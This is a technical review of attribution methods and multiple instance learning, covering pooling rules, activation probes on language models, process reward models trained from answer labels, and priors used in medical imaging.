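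The benchmark measures agreement with grammar, and therefore plausibility. Arras and colleagues used only sentences that the model got right, which makes it likely that the model used the subject but doesn't prove it. The scores also depend on the labels. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in the sentence as the label, even when it belonged to another verb, and ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 there on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 here. The comparison left out DecompX and DePass, and Hong and colleagues did not test DePass against DecompX or AttnLRP.

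### What complete scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for a large class of methods, you can't safely infer from a positive contribution that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a contribution of zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make these inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

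The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. For completeness, the baseline may also be a whole dataset, with the average output over it in place of a single output. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

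- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Three networks with one feature each show how the proof works. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Network A computes x. Network B computes 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But near the input, raising x increases A's output and reduces B's. Network C equals A above x = 0.5, but drops steeply as x decreases below 0.5, reaching −4 at the baseline. C behaves like A near the input, but completeness gives its feature a score of 5.

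The same construction works with many features. If the network depends on only one of them, linearity reduces the problem to that feature alone. Bending the function far from the input can then produce any score without changing the behaviour nearby. Suppose a user applies some test to the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

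where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correctly identifying each kind. Tossing a coin, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Worst cases may be rare in trained networks, and Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, for suitable baselines. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range, and used the scores to predict the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image result is less worrying because each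 feature was a single pixel, and few users care about one pixel.

A more important reply is that these methods measure the whole change from the baseline to the input. A and B both rise by 1 over that range, so a score of 1 is correct for both. The mistake is to use that score to predict the effect of a small change near the input. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, A's feature would score 0.1 and B's −0.1, which are the right signs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the baseline now lies inside the neighbourhood. Someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change should therefore use the changed input as the baseline, if the method allows it.

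The proof is for features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It does not cover a word that is either present or absent, but AND and OR lead to much the same conclusion for words, because removing a word with a Shapley value of 1/2 can change the output by 1 (AND) or by 0 (OR). The theorem as stated also does not cover LRP, DecompX and DePass, because they divide the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline. This is not evidence that they predict changes any better, and holding attention weights fixed gives some reason to expect that they don't.

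Hong and colleagues interpret the theorem too broadly when they cite it as a problem for gradient-based methods in general. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. It fails for larger changes, where the slope at the input may no longer apply.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives five random trials at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, they estimate that about 20,000 trials are needed. The method is feasible for a handful of words or a few regions of a slide, but the number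 of trials grows exponentially with the number of parts.

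## Pooling local scores into one output

When only whole inputs have labels, the pooling function affects what a network learns about the parts. Training compares the pooled score with the label, then adjusts each local score according to how strongly the pooled score depends on it. Two networks with the same layers and data can therefore learn different local scores if one pools by the maximum and the other by the mean.

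### Six rules on the same three scores

Suppose a network gives each part i a probability pᵢ of being positive, and the three parts of one input get 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. P is the pooled score and n is the number of parts.

| Rule | Pooled score P | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.90 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.40 |
| Top-k | mean of the k highest scores | 0.55 (k = 2) |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | 0.93 |
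| Linear softmax | (p₁² + … + pₙ²)/(p₁ + … + pₙ) | 0.72 |
| Softmax, temperature τ | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/τ) | 0.54 (τ = 1), 0.90 (τ = 0.1) |

If the parts are independent, noisy-or is the probability that at least one is positive. Linear softmax is a weighted average in which each score is its own weight. Softmax pooling is also a weighted average, and it approaches the maximum as its temperature τ goes to zero and the mean as τ grows. Attention-based MIL uses a weighted average too, but a part's weight need not increase with its score.

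Depending on the pooling rule, the same local scores give outputs from 0.40 to 0.93. With a cut-off of 0.5, this input would be classified as negative using the mean and positive using any other rule.

### Which parts each rule trains

The usual loss is −log P for a positive input and −log(1 − P) for a negative one, so training raises P on positive inputs and lowers it on negative ones. How far each local score moves depends on the derivative of P with respect to that score.

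| Rule | Derivative for part i | At 0.9 | At 0.2 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 for the highest score, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1/n | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Top-2 | 1/2 for the two highest, 0 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Noisy-or | product of (1 − pⱼ) over the other parts | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Linear softmax | (2pᵢ − P)/(p₁ + … + pₙ) | 0.90 | −0.26 | −0.43 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | (wᵢ/τ)(τ + pᵢ − P) | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
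| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | same formula | 1.01 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

Maximum pooling trains only the highest-scoring part in each update. In "She go to school with two friend", if "go" already has the highest score, the update raises that score and the network learns nothing from "friend". In a correct sentence, the update lowers only the highest word score, but another word then becomes the highest, so all the scores fall over many updates. The typical local error is therefore a missed positive. Training can also be unstable, because which part scores highest is close to random at the start, and that part receives the whole update.

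Mean pooling has the opposite fault: it encourages false alarms. If 1% of the patches on a slide are cancerous and the network labels every patch correctly, the pooled probability P is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6, as high as for a serious mistake. Training can then reduce the loss only by raising the scores of healthy patches.

Top-k pooling requires guessing how many parts are positive. If k = 10 and a sentence contains one wrong word, training also raises the scores of nine correct words. With k = 1, top-k pooling is the same as maximum pooling.

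Noisy-or handles negative inputs well. Its loss on them is −log(1 − p₁) − … − log(1 − pₙ), so it trains each part as a separate negative example, as the standard MIL assumption implies. Positive inputs are harder because once one part scores 0.9, the derivatives for the others shrink to a tenth or less of what they would be if that part scored zero, so a second error gets little training. Small scores also add up in long inputs. Thirty words at 0.1 each give a P of 0.96, which fits the positive label even though no word comes near a cut-off of 0.5.

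On a positive input, linear softmax raises the scores above P/2 (0.36 in the example) and lowers the rest. Several positive parts can rise together, unlike with the maximum, and the scores separate into high and low groups. However, a true positive that starts with a low score can be pushed further down. On a negative input the directions reverse, so the parts at 0.2 and 0.1 each rise until P falls below twice their score.

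For softmax pooling, the dividing line is P − τ. When the temperature τ is 1 or more, no score can fall below that line, so the scores of all parts of a positive input rise. When τ is 0.1, the line in the example is 0.80. The two low parts are below it, but their weights are so small that their scores hardly change.

A quick way to check a rule is to give it correct local labels and see whether it returns the correct global label. For a sentence of 20 words with one error, the maximum, noisy-or and linear softmax all return 1, while the mean returns 0.05. Softmax returns 0.13 at τ = 1 and over 0.99 at τ = 0.1. For a slide with one cancerous patch in 10,000, softmax at τ = 0.1 returns 0.69, so larger sets need lower temperatures.

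### Locating sounds in recordings

Sound researchers had to choose between these rules early, because people often label a recording with the sounds in it, such as a siren, but not with the times at which they occur. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions for Sound Event Detection with Weak Labeling* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2019) examined the derivatives and results of the maximum, the mean, linear softmax, exponential softmax and attention, mainly to see how well each rule located sounds in time. Attention was the most popular choice at the time, but linear softmax worked best. This fits the derivatives above, since a siren lasts for many moments and linear softmax can raise the scores for all of them while lowering the scores for the silence around them.

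### Pooling over a language model's activations

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's internal vectors (its activations) as input. There is one vector per token, so classifying a whole text requires pooling the token scores into one. Recent studies disagree about whether taking the maximum works well.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as some requests for medical advice. They used vectors from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, trained the probes on texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets. They compared six ways of pooling across tokens, which were the mean, the maximum, the last token, a softmax-weighted average, attention, and the maximum of a rolling average.

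Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUC on the development data, above 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last token did poorly throughout. The two kinds of maximum came close to the best methods only on one set of medical dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may decide the label. They argue that in most conversations the stakes depend on the whole text. They had also removed training examples that a word-count classifier could sort by telltale words. This sensible precaution may have put the maximum at a disadvantage, since it works best when a few words are decisive.

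The maximum did worse still in Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They looked for one direction in a model's vector space that separates true answers from false ones, and another that separates positive reviews from negative ones. A text's score is the product of the relevant direction and one of the text's vectors. The table gives the AUC on held-out texts.

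| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

The maximum did worse in all six cases, but the comparison was uneven. For the maximum, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the direction from last-token vectors only, then applied it to every token. Suppose the last token scores 2 after a true answer and 0 after a false one, but some word in the middle of nearly every answer scores 3. The maximum is then 3 for nearly all answers, so it can't separate true from false, even though the direction works on the last token. For the mean, they estimated a new direction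 from averaged vectors, so training and use matched. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show that a direction estimated from all tokens would do worse, and they didn't test one.

Two other studies from 2026 had better results with the maximum. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified sentences from company reports and news as environmental, social or governance-related. They tried three poolings on four language models and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy for each of the twelve combinations of model and topic. That was the maximum six times, the last token five times and the mean once. The differences can be small. On governance, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 0.864 with the maximum and 0.860 with the last token.

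Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *Error Understanding in Program Code*, trained classifiers to assign up to eleven types of error to students' Python programs. With a linear classifier on top of the CodeT5+ model, maximum pooling beat both mean and attention pooling. They trained the mean variant at a lower learning rate, so only the comparison with attention isolates the effect of the pooling rule. In a larger experiment with a recurrent layer between the language model and the classifier, maximum pooling gave a higher weighted F1 than attention for six of the seven language models that trained properly. These were single runs, though, and one of the six differences was only 0.0006.

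The designs explain a good part of the disagreement:

| Study | Maximum over | Classifier trained on | Result for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | token scores | the pooled score | usually below the mean, softmax and attention |
| Sadeghi and Becker | token scores | last-token vectors | below the last token in 6 of 6 cases |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | each entry of the token vectors | the pooled vector | best in 6 of 12 cases |
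| Amin and colleagues | each entry of the token vectors | the pooled vector | above the mean and attention |

"Max pooling" refers to two operations that one shouldn't expect to perform alike. Taking the maximum of the scores keeps one number from one token, whereas taking the maximum of the vectors lets many tokens affect the prediction. Schmaltz's classifier and Fujikawa and Sato's detector of false answers both use the maximum of the vectors, and both did well. The choice of operation may not fully explain the results, because the studies also had different tasks.

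The last token gives mixed results, probably because they depend on how the text ends. In the study of company reports, each sentence was placed in a prompt that asked about the topic and often ended in "Final answer:", so the last vector came from the point where the model was about to answer. A conversation, by contrast, can end with anything. Relying on one position also makes a probe more sensitive to wording. When Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompts for the governance topic, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with the last token and by 0.6 to 2.4 with the mean.

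The mean is also better for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. The same study built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences on the topic, and correlated the probe's score with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever pooling method had classified single sentences best. A maximum over sentence scores would measure this poorly, since it is about the same for one relevant sentence as for nine.

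All four studies judged the pooled verdict on the whole text. None tested whether the individual tokens with high scores were the right ones.

### Finding the first wrong step

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in steps, it is easy to check the final answer but expensive to pay people to mark the first wrong step. A process reward model scores each step, and developers use these scores to choose between several solutions or to train the model that writes them. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model using only the correctness of final answers. Their method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), treats the task as multiple instance learning.

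Each part is a prefix, made up of the question and the first t steps, and its local label is 1 if it contains an error. Jia and colleagues chose prefixes over single steps because it is unclear what it means for a later step to be correct once it builds on a mistake. The labels along a chain can therefore only change from 0 to 1, and the label of the whole chain is their maximum, which is the standard MIL assumption. The first prefix with a score above the cut-off identifies the first wrong step.

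In one example, a solution counts the ways to seat 14 delegates from three countries. The third of its four steps multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The correct labels for the four steps are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained model's scores were 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

Earlier methods that use only final answers fall into two groups, one of which spreads credit evenly across steps. For example, ImplicitPRM scores a solution by how much more probable it is under a trained model than under the original one. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over the steps, so training penalises every step of a wrong solution equally, as mean pooling does. In the delegates problem, it would penalise the two correct steps as much as the faulty multiplication.

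The other group uses rollouts. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step's score depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. If the problem is hard and only 2 of 16 continuations succeed, a correct step scores 0.13. A faulty step may score well if the continuations correct the error. Rollouts also require extra computation, because each score needs several new continuations. Jia and colleagues correctly object that neither approach ties credit to whether the step is correct. A rollout score is still useful as an estimate of a solution's chances from that step on, which someone choosing between unfinished solutions may want to know.

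### Why the maximum collapsed onto the last prefix

Jia and colleagues first tried maximum pooling, which matches the definition of the chain's label as the maximum of the prefix labels. Accuracy at finding errors rose early in training and then collapsed. They averaged the trained model's scores over 1,024 wrong solutions and found them near zero at every position except the last, where they rose sharply because the model had learned to evaluate only the final answer.

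The last prefix contains the whole solution, including the answer, so it alone is enough to predict the label. The table compares three sets of scores for a wrong four-step solution whose first error is in step 3.

| Scores | Maximum | Mean | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last prefix) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.980 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct labels) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
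| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the maximum, all three get a perfect score, so the loss doesn't distinguish the correct labels from the others. Training then tends towards whatever is easiest to learn, and the last prefix is the easiest to judge. Attention could fail in the same way, by putting all its weight on the last prefix. Softmax pooling at least gives the correct labels a better score than the collapsed ones. Jia and colleagues therefore adopted it, noting that a 2017 study of sound events had already used a version without an adjustable temperature.

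Softmax pooling also ranks the third row above the second, even though the third row marks the two correct prefixes as errors. The only check on this is that correct prefixes also occur in solutions with the right answer, where high scores are penalized.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem depends on this last point. It assumes that there is a number M such that, for any group of correct prefixes, wrong solutions containing one of them are at most M times as common as right solutions containing one. Given M and a maximum number of steps N, at a low enough temperature the expected loss has a single minimum, at which every prefix has its true label, except prefixes that occur with probability zero. A second theorem shows that if the loss approaches its minimum, the scores approach the true labels.

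The proof has two steps. First, prefixes with an error occur only in wrong solutions, and raising such a prefix's score to 1 always increases P, so it can only reduce the loss. Second, lowering the positive scores of correct prefixes to zero reduces the loss on right solutions. This may increase the loss on wrong ones, but at a low temperature the increase is tiny, because the prefixes with errors already dominate the average. The assumption limits the number of wrong solutions for each right one, so the reduction outweighs the increase.

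An example shows why the temperature matters. Suppose every solution has two steps, where the first is always correct and the second is wrong in four out of five solutions. The second prefix contains the answer, so assume it gets the correct score, 1 or 0. We want to find the score for the first prefix that gives the lowest loss.

- With mean pooling it is 1. A score of 0 gives P = 0.5 on all four wrong solutions, while a score of 1 gives P = 0.5 only on the one right solution.
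- With softmax at τ = 1 it is about 0.7, so the network would still call a correct step an error.
- With softmax at τ = 0.2 it is 0, because P is already 0.993 on the wrong solutions and there is almost nothing to gain.

The proof gives explicit conditions on the temperature. With u defined by u·eᵘ = (N − 1)/e, they are

τ < 1/(2(u + 1)) and −log(τ(2u + 1)) + M·log(1 − τu) > 0.

For solutions of up to ten steps and M = 4, the conditions require τ to be below about 0.15. The first condition alone requires τ to be below 0.5 in every case. These conditions are sufficient, so a higher temperature may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

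The assumption fails when a problem is so hard that the model that wrote the solutions never solves it. Every correct first step then appears only in wrong solutions, so no finite M exists. The network has to score those steps using what it learned from easier problems, which the theorem does not cover.

### The tension over temperature

A low temperature also has a drawback: the prefix that needs training may get very little. Suppose the last prefix of a wrong solution scores 0.9 and the first prefix containing the error scores 0.5. At τ = 1, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. At τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the rule behaves almost like the maximum and the prefix containing the first error gets hardly any training.

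The derivative makes this worse. In a wrong solution, softmax pooling further lowers every prefix score that is already below P − τ, even if the prefix contains the error, so an early mistake in assigning credit can reinforce itself. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they compute the update. The derivative is then wᵢ, which is always positive. In a test at τ = 0.2, this raised the average F1 for finding errors from 62.46 to 64.31. It doesn't change P or the minimum of the loss, but they note that they have no proof that training reaches that minimum.

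Jia and colleagues use τ = 1 in their main experiments, which is outside the range their proof covers. They chose it by trying twenty values on the MATH problems in the test benchmark, where people had marked the first wrong step. The method therefore needs some step labels, though only to set τ. They accept that answer labels alone could not have guided this choice. The best value also changed a lot with the data, to 0.2 and 0.03 in two later experiments.

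Higher temperatures lowered F1 on GSM8K, a set of easy problems, and raised it on two sets of competition problems. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors, because spreading credit widely helps find errors when there are many but produces false alarms when there are few.

### How well the method finds errors

For the main comparison, they trained on 445,000 solutions from a public dataset, Math-Shepherd, and ignored its rollout-based step labels. They tested on ProcessBench, which has about 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the model finds exactly the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. In a second test, best-of-N, the 7B process reward model picks one of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the score is the share of picks that are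 correct. The last column averages over the three values of N and over three language models that wrote the solutions.

| Method | Credit from | F1, Llama 3.2 3B | F1, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | softmax pooling | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | rollouts, ranking loss | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | uniform | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | rollouts, tree search | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
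| SCAN | rollouts, noise removed | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | rollouts | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Majority vote | – | – | – | 50.2 |

LCA has the highest average in each column. Its lead in finding errors is clear with the smaller model. With the larger one, it leads PQM by 2.1 points, or by about 1 point without the MATH problems used to set the temperature. PQM did better on both sets of competition problems. Three of the other methods, including PQM, also had a threshold tuned on the MATH problems, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but there are no error bars.

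The absolute scores are low. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the 7B version of LCA found the first wrong step in only 11.3% of wrong solutions. It accepted 84.6% of correct ones, so its main fault there was missing errors. The gap was wider with MathShepherd's rollout labels, where the corresponding figures were 4.2% and 91.3%.

MathShepherd and SCAN were among the worst at finding errors but close to LCA at picking solutions. This makes sense if rollouts measure a solution's chance of success, which is what best-of-N rewards. With 8 solutions to choose from, SCAN was slightly ahead of LCA for two of the three writers. With 64, LCA picked a correct solution 35.4%, 67.8% and 71.4% of the time for the three writers, compared with 22.8%, 63.2% and 70.6% for a majority vote, so the gain was largest for the weakest writer.

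LCA ranks solutions by multiplying the steps' scores. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, this gives the same order as noisy-or, so the method pools one way during training and another when ranking solutions.

### Softmax pooling against other rules

To compare pooling rules on cleaner data, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions that people had checked for the first error, half of which had no errors. They reduced these annotations to one label per solution and trained Qwen3 4B on those labels. Softmax pooling at τ = 0.2 had an average F1 of 64.31 on ProcessBench. It beat the mean of the scores, the mean of the vectors, attention, and a rule that multiplies each score by a separate attention weight, and it came close to a model trained on all the step labels.

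This is the best evidence for the method, since the close match suggests that step labels add little once the solution labels are clean. But the comparison favours softmax pooling over rules with nothing to tune, because 0.2 was the best of several values on the same benchmark. It also left out noisy-or and linear softmax, the rule that had worked best for sounds.

Labels from final answers are noisier, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Jia and colleagues simulated this by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labeled "correct", F1 fell only from 64.31 to 61.95. Such noise therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between the F1 of 64 here and the 40 in the main comparison, which used a different language model and different solutions.

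Outside mathematics, softmax pooling performed nearly as well as full supervision but did not produce a usable detector. On questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, it had an F1 of 46.01 at τ = 0.03, compared with 49.45 for a model trained on step labels. It found the first error in 75.6% of faulty solutions but accepted only 33.1% of correct ones. The model trained on step labels accepted 36.4%, so most of the difficulty lies in the task or the data, not the pooling.

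Taking the maximum of the prefix labels can also give the wrong label when a model corrects itself. If it makes an error in step 3, fixes it in step 5 and reaches the right answer, the prefix labels go from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The chain's label is then 0, although the maximum of its prefix labels is 1. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting the retracted steps before scoring, so that a fall in the score would mark a successful correction. They haven't tested this, and it would need a reliable way to identify the retracted steps.

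## Adding prior knowledge about the parts

Many different sets of local scores can fit the same global label, and the pooling function removes only some of this ambiguity. People usually know something else about the parts, for example that most words in a learner's essay are correct or that a tumour tends to fill neighbouring patches. A belief of this kind is called a prior. Researchers usually add it as a penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the local scores conflict with the belief. The penalty can rule out bad solutions that fit the global labels, but it can also rule out the right one if the belief is false.

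### When positive parts are rare

Rei and Søgaard based their penalties on two beliefs about sentences. Some of the tokens in any sentence are correct, and a sentence has errors only if its label says so. Their network gives each token a score ã between 0 and 1 and the sentence a score p. For a sentence with label y (1 if faulty, 0 if correct), the loss is

(p − y)² + γ[(min ã)² + (max ã − y)²],

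where γ sets the strength of the penalties. They resolve an ambiguity described earlier, in which token scores of 0.9 and 0.3 led to the same sentence prediction as 0.3 and 0.1. In a faulty sentence the penalties come to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for the first pair and 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 for the second, so training prefers the first.

Schmaltz adapted the idea to the token scores traced back from the sentence logit. This min-max loss has two terms:

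- L_min = −log(1 − σ(s_min)), where s_min is the lowest token score in the sentence.
- L_max = −log σ(s_max) if the sentence is faulty and −log(1 − σ(s_max)) if it is correct, where s_max is the highest token score.

In "She go to school", the token scores are −0.5, 2.1, −0.5 and −1.3. L_min is 0.24 and L_max is 0.12. Both are small because the lowest score is well below zero and the highest is well above it. If the label were "correct", L_max would be 2.22 and training would strongly reduce the score for "go".

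The logarithms help when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose a token in a correct sentence has a score of 0.99 after the sigmoid. The slope of the squared penalty with respect to the sigmoid's input is only 0.02, so training hardly corrects the mistake. With the logarithm, the slope is 0.99.

Schmaltz first trained the classifier on sentence labels and then fine-tuned it with the average of the two terms. The table shows how this fine-tuning affected token labeling on the FCE essays, along with results for two methods that use token labels. The F1 values in the last two rows are calculated from the precision and recall.

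| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 47.67 | 36.70 | 44.98 | 41.47 |
| Sentence labels, then min-max loss | 54.87 | 29.10 | 46.62 | 38.04 |
| Sentence labels, cut-off set on 1,000 token-labelled sentences | 63.89 | 23.27 | 47.36 | 34.11 |
| Labels on every token | 75.00 | 31.40 | 58.70 | 44.27 |

The min-max loss reduced the share of words marked as errors from about 12% to 8%, although about 15% were errors. One would expect this, because the loss's two terms train at most two tokens per sentence. In a correct sentence, they lower the highest and lowest scores. In a sentence with errors, they lower the lowest score and raise only the highest, so they never raise the score of a second error.

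The loss may have done no more than move the cut-off. The model trained with it had precision and recall almost exactly between those of the original model at its normal and tuned cut-offs, so a suitable cut-off on the original model would probably have given much the same result. But the loss has the advantage of achieving this without token labels. On another held-out sample of 972 sentences, the gain in F0.5 was larger, from 44.9 to 49.6.

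The strictness also depends on how many training sentences are correct. Schmaltz added 50,000 correct news sentences to the training essays and tested on essays mixed with other news sentences. With the min-max loss, precision rose from 26.64 to 61.80 and recall fell from 40.13 to 11.67. Probably about a quarter of the training sentences now had errors, so most updates only lowered scores.

The assumption that some parts are negative can fail for short inputs. If a faulty input has a single token, that token is both the lowest and the highest, and the two terms balance at a score of 0, which is a probability of 0.5. The assumption can also fail for a small biopsy that consists entirely of tumour. L_min would then lower the score of the lowest-scoring tumour patch, which is the one whose score most needs to rise.

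### When neighbouring parts share a label

A slice of a CT scan that shows bleeding usually lies next to another that does. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, start from this regularity. They extend smooth attention, a method that some of them had introduced in 2023, which adds a penalty to attention-based MIL:

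E = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

Here fᵢ is the attention value of part i before the softmax, and Aᵢⱼ is positive if parts i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus λE, where λ is the strength of the prior.

Consider five patches in a row, with A = 1 for each pair of neighbours:

| Attention values | E |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 18 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
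| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The penalty is highest for an isolated spot, so it suppresses stray false alarms, but a metastasis that fits in one patch is penalised in the same way. The penalty is also lower for a gradual slope than for a sharp edge, although real tumours often have sharp edges, and it is lowest for a map with no information.

Castro-Macías and colleagues protect edges by making Aᵢⱼ smaller when the two patches have dissimilar vectors. If the weight across the edge in the second row were 0.1, the penalty for that row would be 0.9 instead of 9. If the vectors don't distinguish tumour from healthy tissue, the penalty will still smooth across the edge between them.

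The prior would be a poor fit for grammatical errors. With equal weights, the penalty on the token scores of "She go to school" is 14.2, and lowering the score of "go" from 2.1 to 0 would reduce it to 1.1. The penalty would therefore discourage the one correct detection. The prior is better suited to false statements in generated text, which often span a phrase, and HaMI uses a similar prior to detect them.

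The 2025 version treats the attention values as uncertain. Its prior distribution is proportional to exp(−E), which makes smooth maps more probable. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each part's attention value. To classify an input, the method draws several sets of attention values and averages the resulting predictions. The loss replaces E with a measure of the distance between the network's distribution and the prior. This distance equals E evaluated at the means, plus a term for the variances and a constant. If the variances are zero, the method reduces to ordinary smooth attention.

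The variances are useful as a warning, but they depend on the prior as well as the image. For a part whose edge weights add up to D, the prior alone favours a variance of 1/(2D). With edge weights of 1, that is 1/8 for a patch with four neighbours and 1/4 for a corner patch with two. A map of the variances may therefore show some uncertainty at the edge of the tissue that is unrelated to what the patches look like.

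The tests used 1,150 CT scans labelled for bleeding, about 10,600 prostate biopsies and the 400 lymph node slides of Camelyon16. Compared with plain attention-based MIL, the probabilistic version raised the AUC from 0.879 to 0.902 on the CT scans, from 0.978 to 0.981 on the biopsies and from 0.975 to 0.979 on the lymph nodes. When the model already had a transformer to share information between parts, the prior made little difference, and on the CT scans the probabilistic version did slightly worse than the same model without a prior.

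The evidence on localisation is weaker. Castro-Macías and colleagues show example maps with fewer isolated false alarms than those from several competing methods, and in some of these maps the wrongly scored patches have high variance. They report no score for agreement with the labelled slices or patches, and acknowledge that the average attention does not always match the local labels.

### When the share of positive parts is known

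Surgeons remove tissue because it contains a tumour, so few slides of surgical specimens are tumour-free, and a classifier of "tumour" against "no tumour" has almost no negative examples. Another kind of label is often available, because pathologists outline the tumour on the slide with a pen before molecular tests, and simple software can convert the outline into the tumour's share of the tissue area. D'Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi (2025), in *No negatives needed*, trained networks to predict this share.

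Their simplest model scores each patch and averages the scores, and the loss is the squared difference between this average and the true share of tumour in the slide. This removes the main fault of mean pooling, because a slide with 1% tumour now has a target of 0.01, so correct patch scores give a loss of zero.

The share still doesn't determine which patches are positive. In a slide of four patches with a share of 0.25, scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 match the share exactly, and so do four scores of 0.25. The network has to learn to tell positive patches from negative ones by comparing slides, because tumour-like patches are more common in slides with a higher share. If every slide had the same share, the network could learn nothing about location from the shares.

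D'Amato and colleagues tested this on five collections and compared the local scores with tumour masks. Segmentation software produced most of the masks and the shares used for training, so these shares were more accurate than shares estimated from pen marks would be. The table shows the AUC for separating tumour patches from other patches. The attention model averages the patch scores using learned weights.

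| Collection | Attention weights | Patch scores, attention model | Patch scores, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast surgery | 0.539 | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| Colon surgery | 0.568 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | 0.511 | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Colorectal biopsies | 0.648 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Skin | 0.738 | 0.786 | 0.793 |

The patch scores locate tumour well, especially in the surgical specimens. Plain averaging works as well as attention. The attention weights are close to chance at locating tumour on three collections, and on some slides they are inverted, with the highest weights on healthy tissue.

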